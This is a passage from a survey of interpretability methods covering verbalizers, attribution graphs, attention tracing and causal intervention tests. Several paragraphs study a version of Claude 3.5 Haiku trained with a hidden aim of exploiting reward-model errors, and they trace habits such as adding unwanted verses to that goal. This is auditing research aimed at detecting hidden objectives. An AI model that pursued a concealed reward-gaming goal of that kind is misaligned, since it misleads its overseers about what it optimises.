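A description can be true without showing what the activation represents. If an activation identifies the United States, a verbalizer asked about the currency can answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, even if the model under study was not representing the dollar. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier verbalizers on such questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the original text.

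Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, which the verbalizers could not have learned. The verbalizers scored zero on every question about these people. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the facts and the model under study had not. The verbalizer still often answered correctly, so the answers must have come from its own training.

A related problem is that oracles, which learn to predict the words near an activation, may recover the nearby text and answer from that. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test with maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. The researchers gave the oracle only the activations for phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification to both problems in 53 of 54 pairs and never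 correctly identified the missing information. On other problems, 49.4% of its answers were too vague to be useful.

The secret-word experiment is stronger evidence that oracles can read activations, because the same oracle had to name different words for different models. Its 21% success rate was for ordinary words that the oracle already knew, so it doesn't contradict the failure of earlier verbalizers on invented facts. Training an oracle further on a particular concept may not help. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles could become unable to name the concept they were fine-tuned on, and were usually confident when they failed, although a simple probe could still find the concept inside them.

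The auditing test with Haiku 3.5 needs a similar control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study. This is a problem for claiming that a particular activation represented reward-model errors, though it matters little if the aim is to discover what knowledge the model contains. Running the same verbalizer on activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the verbalizer's knowledge from what the activations represent. If the text still mentioned the study, the knowledge would be coming from the verbalizer.

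### What would justify relying on the text

Investigators can already use these descriptions to generate ideas, because a wrong idea wastes only the time needed to check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes instead of details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because those are more often true. In the Russian case, the researchers followed this pattern and based their conclusion on the training data they found afterwards.

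To explain a behaviour, the text must also identify its cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help to predict the effects of changing a prompt. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent saw the original conversation and had to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions for either of the two models tested. The NLA text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

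Reconstruction scores are a poor substitute for this kind of test. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that a more accurate reconstruction of a model's activations does not necessarily reproduce its behaviour better.

For a few important properties, independent probes could check individual claims. Dingeto gave the small model Pythia 160M extra training that kept chosen content easy to read from its activations. A new probe then separated true from false claims about that content with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This approach requires changing the model and deciding in advance what to check, so it gives up some of the openness that makes NLAs attractive.

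A convincing general test would give many copies of a capable model different secrets or goals, then describe their activations with a single verbalizer trained only on the original model. Readers would use the descriptions to match each copy to its secret or goal, choosing among closely related alternatives. The answers would have to be ones the verbalizer could not supply from its own knowledge, and the readers should do better than others who saw only the copies' conversations. The researchers would then edit the claims in the descriptions, convert them back into activations and check whether the copies' behaviour changed as expected from the edits. They should report separate error rates for themes, details and causes, because a verbalizer that reliably identifies the subject of a conversation may still be unreliable about why the model answered as it did.

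## Tracing how parts combine to produce an output

To explain a model's output, researchers need to know which parts influenced which others, as well as what each part does. They first looked for circuits by cutting connections between large components, such as attention heads, and seeing which cuts changed the output. Since 2025, many have instead traced how features influence one another on a single prompt.

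### Searching over heads and layers

Because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier heads and MLPs, a researcher can cut one connection without changing the others. For example, they could run a model on the Dallas question and on a second version that mentions Oakland. They would then repeat the Dallas run, replacing an early head's contribution to one late head's input with its value from the Oakland run. They would keep the connection if the probability of "Austin" drops and discard it if the probability barely changes.

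In early work, researchers chose by hand which connections to test, and this is how they found a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies who receives something in a sentence. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a procedure that tests connections one at a time and keeps those that matter for a chosen task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that this takes a lot of compute because each step requires another run of the model. The number of connections between a transformer's input, heads, MLPs and output grows from 11,611 with 12 layers of 12 heads to more than 13 million with 80 layers of 64 heads.

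Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient calculation. If a connection carries the contribution a in the original run and a′ in the altered run, then

effect of cutting the connection ≈ (a′ − a) · g

where g is the gradient of the output score with respect to the receiving component's input. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every connection. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line, which often isn't true. Suppose a ReLU has an input of 1 and the cut would lower it to −4. The gradient predicts that its output will fall by 5, but it can only fall by 1. Later versions of the method improve the approximation.

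Redundancy can make the resulting circuit depend on the order in which connections are tested. If either of two connections can carry the same information, a search that removes them one at a time will discard whichever it tests first and keep the other.

Both the full search and the faster version show which components matter for a task, but not what information those components pass on. Ameisen and colleagues add that a whole head or MLP plays many unrelated roles across different texts, so they trace the connections between features instead.

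### How to build an attribution graph

The first step is to train a more readable substitute for the network's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

z₍ℓ₎ = JumpReLU(E₍ℓ₎h₍ℓ₎)

ŷ₍ℓ₎ = D₍₁→ℓ₎z₍₁₎ + D₍₂→ℓ₎z₍₂₎ + … + D₍ℓ→ℓ₎z₍ℓ₎

Here h₍ℓ₎ is the input to the MLP in layer ℓ, z₍ℓ₎ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ₍ℓ₎ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Training such a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take an estimated 3,800 hours on a single high-end GPU.

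Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the score.

A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error term to each reconstructed MLP output so that it equals the real one. They also freeze the rescaling factors and the attention patterns, which are the shares of attention that each head gives to earlier positions. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly. But the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

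With those quantities fixed, each feature's influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 6, and its connection to a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, so its influence is 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2, a "Dallas" feature 0.5 and an error term 0.5, the total is 6, half of it from "Texas". An attribution graph shows the active features, input tokens, error terms and likely outputs as nodes, and these influences as the connections between them.

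Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection's influence, convert it to a share of the receiving node's input, and add up the influence along every path to the output. Suppose "Texas" supplies 20% of the input to the output "Austin" directly, and also supplies half the input to the "say Austin" feature, which supplies 60% of the input to "Austin". The total influence of "Texas" is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 50%. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

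Finally, a person groups features that play the same role on this prompt. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter, D, mattered, and the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups their explanations needed.

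### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both raise the probability of "Austin", partly through a third group of features that promotes that word. The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the two-step route through Texas operates alongside a shortcut, which the model may have memorised.

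Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested its main claims on Haiku itself. They set the Dallas features to minus two times their usual activation. The Texas features went silent, and the most likely answers became Albany and Sacramento, at about a third each. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for other places, which they had found with similar prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

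| Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The later steps of the circuit evidently work with whichever place the model represents, even an extinct empire. The swap is weaker evidence about how the model normally answers the Dallas question. The researchers pushed the Texas features below zero and the new ones well above their usual level, so the results don't show how much of the original 98% probability of "Austin" came through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut. Setting the Texas features to a normal inactive value would give a better estimate. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often need exaggerated changes to alter the output,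 and suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is the impression of the people who developed the method, since they had no fixed criterion for "satisfying". They also caution that their published examples are successes, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Others can now test the method with software Anthropic released for making the graphs on popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

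Error terms are one reason for the failures. They have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so any path that reaches one stops there. In one case, a user sent a partly scrambled request for malware that searches for passwords. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious problem for safety work, which often concerns unusual prompts.

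The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's absence can determine the answer. Claude has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. A standard graph of a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan omits them because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing the question with one about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. This worked because they already suspected that familiarity mattered.

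The substitute may also take different steps from the original. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the 18-layer model. The graphs are therefore good for choosing which connections to test, but those connections still need to be tested.

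Researchers can trace influence between the network's own neurons instead of using a substitute. This requires no extra training and introduces no error terms from reconstructing the MLPs. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a complete circuit-tracing method on them. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their own measures, but they compared different methods and discarded weak neuron activations.

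### Why attention goes where it does

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out a central part of many computations. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

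In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. If the residual streams at the query and key positions are sums of features, a head's attention score (the dot product of query and key) is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ M gⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and gⱼ are the same for the key position, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention score. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 pairs, so researchers look only at the strongest.

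Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each connection in the graph. Features several layers apart can influence each other through enormously many sequences of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer of attention. But connections through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and may be harder to interpret or more specific to the prompt.

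In the "Aunt Sally" case, one set of heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when only a few change.

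The method also partly explained how a model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Certain attention heads attended to the option "1945" because "correct answer" features were active there, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But error terms hid how the model had determined that 1945 was correct.

When Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and others if it didn't. The researchers found no clear evidence of the more expected method, which is to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, which suggests that they check for agreement more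 generally.

The attention a position receives depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. With only two positions, a score of 4 gets 95% of the attention against a score of 1, but only 27% against a score of 5. A full explanation of where attention goes therefore also has to cover why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones, and they set aside the effect of word order.

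The large number of feature pairs is another obstacle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few small subspaces in which queries and keys match, instead of listing pairs of dictionary features. It reports finding interpretable components in large language models. If a few such components explain most of an attention head's behaviour, researchers would have much less to examine.

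### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one output token, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At two hours per token, explaining a 2,000-token answer would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Each graph also treats the text written so far as input, so a graph for the tenth step of an argument would show a mistake in the third step only as part of that input.

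Researchers can still trace a few important tokens. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and told it that the user had got a final answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The graph suggested that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer to 1, 2 or 3, its reasoning ended at the new number each time. On a similar problem with an easy square root, the model kept to the correct answer.

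This experiment tested the explanation on new prompts, which is more convincing than a graph alone. But the researchers already suspected what they would find and chose the token themselves. The graph also couldn't show why the model attended to the user's answer. A method for long reasoning would have to find the decisive tokens automatically and connect the graphs for different steps.

### From one prompt to many

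A graph depends on the attention patterns, error terms and feature activations of one prompt, and any of these may differ on the next. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in the version of Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of exploiting reward-model errors. The model tended to add an unwanted verse after a poem, and suppressing features for reward-model errors cut the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%. It also tended to recommend chocolate in soup, but there the route through those features was weak, and features for ordinary recipes accounted for most of the effect. Someone who saw only the poem's graph might conclude that all the habits came mainly from one hidden goal, while the soup's graph would suggest separate habits.

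Comparing graphs is difficult because features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features even more specific. Two graphs may therefore share a mechanism but no features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalisation they can see as a lower bound on how much the model generalises.

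Researchers can also study the transcoder's weights, which stay the same for every prompt. Many of the largest are interference weights between features that are never active together, so Ameisen and colleagues weight each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This makes the connections easier to interpret, but it can hide inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the weighted connection between them is zero.

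Addition is the most complete example so far, because researchers can check every case. For 36 + 59, Haiku uses one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

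Ameisen and colleagues then ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could see exactly which sums activated each feature, and most connections between the features made sense. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, based on examples in ordinary text, but the full set of sums showed that it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. Few other behaviours have a complete list of cases that researchers can check.

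To test the Dallas circuit convincingly, researchers would first commit to an explanation, using a few graphs to list the features for each state, the features for saying a capital, and the strength of every intervention. They would then choose new cities in all 50 states and write the question in several wordings and languages. Swapping each state for every other gives 2,450 pairs, and the researchers would use the circuit to predict the answer for each. They would report every failure and run the same swaps with unrelated features as a control.

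The model's mistakes would be especially informative, because anyone who knows geography can predict the correct answers without knowing the circuit. If the model represents a city as being in the wrong state, the two-step circuit would produce that state's capital, while a memorised shortcut could still produce the right answer. If researchers could predict these errors from the state features before seeing the answers, they would have good evidence that the circuit describes how the model usually finds a capital. They could then test whether the same account works for other two-step facts, such as the currency of the country where a city lies.

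## Testing an explanation by changing the network

A proposed circuit is a causal claim, so researchers test it by changing part of the network and observing the effect. This gives better evidence than a pattern in the activations, but a wrong explanation can still pass the test.

### From a claim to an experiment

A test needs a prediction that could fail. For the Dallas question, one such prediction is that giving the Texas features the values they have in a question about Oakland will lower the probability of "Austin" by at least half without affecting the model's French. "The Texas features matter for the Dallas question" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

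The researcher then has to choose what to put in place of a part's normal activation.

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. This is simple but arbitrary. If a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, zero is a far larger change than any text would produce, and later parts may depend on the usual value of about 10.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average over a reference set of texts. It removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
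- **Resample ablation** uses the activation from another text. When the researcher picks a text that differs in one relevant respect, this is activation patching.

A researcher can patch activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, or do the reverse. In each case, the researcher can patch either the proposed circuit or everything outside it, which gives four experiments.

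| Prompt the model reads | Parts that get values from the other prompt | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit | The answer disappears |
| Original | Everything else | The answer survives |
| Altered | The circuit | The answer returns |
| Altered | Everything else | The answer stays missing |

The first and last rows test whether the circuit is necessary for the behaviour, and the middle two test whether it is sufficient. These tests can disagree about the same part. In a network that needs either part A or part B to produce the correct answer, removing A alone leaves the answer correct, so A looks unnecessary, but restoring A alone is enough to recover the answer. In a network that needs both parts, removing A makes the answer wrong, and restoring A alone does not correct it. A researcher who ran only one kind of experiment would miss A in one of the two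 networks.

The last step is to run two controls. The same intervention should not affect unrelated behaviour, and an equally large intervention on randomly chosen parts should have a smaller effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows why both are needed. In five language models, the heads and MLPs that recurred in a task's circuits mattered more than random sets of the same size, but circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. Someone who compared them only with random parts would have wrongly concluded that those MLPs had a special role in each task. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied from one example to the next.

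### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. They examined how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one. It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

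The proposed algorithm is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including several supporting groups. Most of them matter at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit uses 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

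To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside it with their average activations on sentences that had the same structure but three different names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next and remove the information about which name. They then defined three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the parts in C work normally, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every part ablated. Later work often scores faithfulness on a normalised scale:

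faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated model. Wang and colleagues left out the ablated baseline, F(∅). Their circuit's logit difference, F(C), was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, which gives a ratio of 87%. The omission probably matters little here, because a model with no information about the names should on average favour neither, so F(∅) should be close to zero. It can matter a lot with other measures. If a circuit gets 80% of two-way choices right, the full model 99% and the ablated model 50%, the simple ratio is 81% but the normalised score is 61%.

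Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every set K of parts in the circuit, this difference should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the network where either A or B is enough, a circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes A from both, the circuit fails while the model carries on with B, so the circuit is incomplete. (Barez and colleagues use the word for the share of a behaviour that the parts explain, which is closer to faithfulness here.)

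Minimality requires every part to earn its place. For each part v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that this difference is large:

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

The set K is included to account for redundant parts. In the same network, if a circuit contains both A and B, removing A has no effect unless B is also removed.

Wang and colleagues' circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. It did less well on completeness. The circuit closely matched the full model when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups from both, but a search for the most damaging sets found one that produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. They also tested a smaller circuit that left out several of the groups. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of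 the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, so a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

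### The same circuit can get very different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with different ablation methods.

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole heads | Substantially higher, with a median well above 100% in one version |
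| Use activations from single sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate heads outside the circuit's chosen positions only, or at every position | Lower when every position counts |
| Take the averages over more sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences that name the giver first instead of second | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Substantially higher |

A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the rest of the model must weaken that effect on balance.

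The last row of the table concerns how scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores varied widely even without these outliers. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore match it on few individual sentences.

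Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the circuit has to do. With zero ablation, the circuit must include the parts that work out that a name comes next. Averages from similar sentences already supply that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine which circuit is best. But no one's theory of how GPT-2 finds indirect objects includes a preference for one order of names, or for more sentences in the average. If a circuit's score depends heavily on such details, a single figure like 87% is too precise.

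### How a test can mislead

When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts can compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, most of which had already been doing something similar or copying both names, took over their function. A researcher relying on a simple test of necessity would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues had found them by altering only what each head sent directly to the output, which left the other heads unaffected. They suspected that the backups exist because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which would favor redundancy, but they did not test this.

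An intervention can also push the network into a state that no text produces. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this is common across a wide range of methods, and some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Such a state is harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation. However, it could trigger a computation that the network never normally performs but that happens to give the predicted answer.

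Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked for this by planting extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway started with units of the form ReLU(u · x − b), with b set slightly above the largest value that u · x reached on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive unless an intervention pushed x beyond its normal range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off and repeated the intervention to see whether its effect had depended on them.

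Rejecting interventions that move activations far from normal ones did not filter out the misleading ones. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest normal activation separated right from wrong mechanisms with scores of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the misleading interventions tended to stay closer to normal activations than the others did. A better check was to hold every later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

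The third problem arises when researchers look for a direction in activation space instead of testing a whole head. They often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the output as they predicted. The search can succeed by combining two unrelated directions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with a claim that is obviously false, that a model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". Take a model with a direction for number, and add a neuron that is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman but has no outgoing connections. The neuron cannot affect anything. Now suppose that the number direction is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The two coordinates, gender first, are

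man: (−1, −0.5)  woman: (1, −0.5)

A search could choose the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Giving "man" the value that "woman" has along this diagonal adds (1, 1) to its coordinates, making them (0, 0.5). The number coordinate is now plural, so the model writes "are". The two sentences differ in the useless neuron, and the diagonal turns that difference into a change in the number coordinate, so the experiment wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb.

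Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related case in which the direction that affects the output is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation from this kind of search can still help predict and control the model. That is a fair defence of the search as a control method, but it does not show that the model normally uses the direction.

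How often this happens by accident is still uncertain. In the models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one search on verb agreement, but they had barred that search from the directions the model mainly uses. So the problem seems rare in the ordinary cases they checked, although their check misses abnormal combinations of normal values.

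### When several explanations pass

Even a test that avoids all of these errors may fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT and are at most three steps deep.

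They found 85 circuits in the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for logical operations that fitted the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two of the possible formulas and swapping neurons' values to find those that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

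Larger networks made the problem worse, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The circuits only had to reproduce the output, a weaker requirement than Wang and colleagues' completeness, and XOR has only four possible inputs. Real language models have far more varied inputs, which could eliminate many of the rival interpretations.

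A stricter test can sometimes show which of several circuits is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Circuits with A alone, B alone or both are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which contains both. Changing one part at a time works better. If the input is 1, setting A to 0 makes the circuit with A alone output 0, but the real network still outputs 1 because of B.

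The problem also exists outside toy networks, but the evidence from language models is less complete because nobody can list all of their circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites recent work in which researchers searched for circuits with little overlap and found several faithful ones for the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

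### Causal abstraction

Saying how many algorithms a network implements requires a definition of "implements". Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm, roughly, if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

For example, an algorithm for the indirect-object task could have one variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the variable is "second" and the answer is Juana. If a researcher copies in the value "first" from another sentence, the algorithm answers Kristi. To make the same change in the network, the researcher needs an alignment map φ, which rewrites the activation h in new coordinates without losing information. Some of these coordinates stand for the variable. The researcher swaps them and converts back:

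h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_other))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The usual form of distributed alignment search learns a φ that only rotates the activation space.

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be so simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes that

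- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- no two inputs give the same activations at any layer
- some activation at each layer can produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps

If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and produce an activation that makes the network give the same output. The map then does all the interesting computation.

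The experiments showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They matched an indirect-object algorithm with 100% accuracy to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, and also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task. But the maps failed on new sentences whose names had not appeared in training, and no type of map exceeded about 50% accuracy for one algorithm on a simpler task.

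### Three ways to narrow the choice

The most common response is to restrict the map. With linear maps, the accuracy for Pythia rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which one would expect if the maps were finding something real. But the restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, and a circular representation like the one for days of the week may not fit. It also doesn't exclude parasite features, since the diagonal in the example about gender is linear. Researchers should at least run the same search on a network with random weights, because if it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence for the explanation.

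New inputs are a stronger check, because a map that fits only its original examples will fail on them. They should differ in ways that the proposed algorithm ignores. The indirect-object algorithm, for example, should work with new names, with extra words between the clauses, and with the names in either order. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested an automatic method that kept 5% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit it found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with filler text did better on the ordinary sentences, at 0.33. All of these scores are poor, so they are better evidence about that search method at that size than about the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even swapping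 in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with guarantees of stability.

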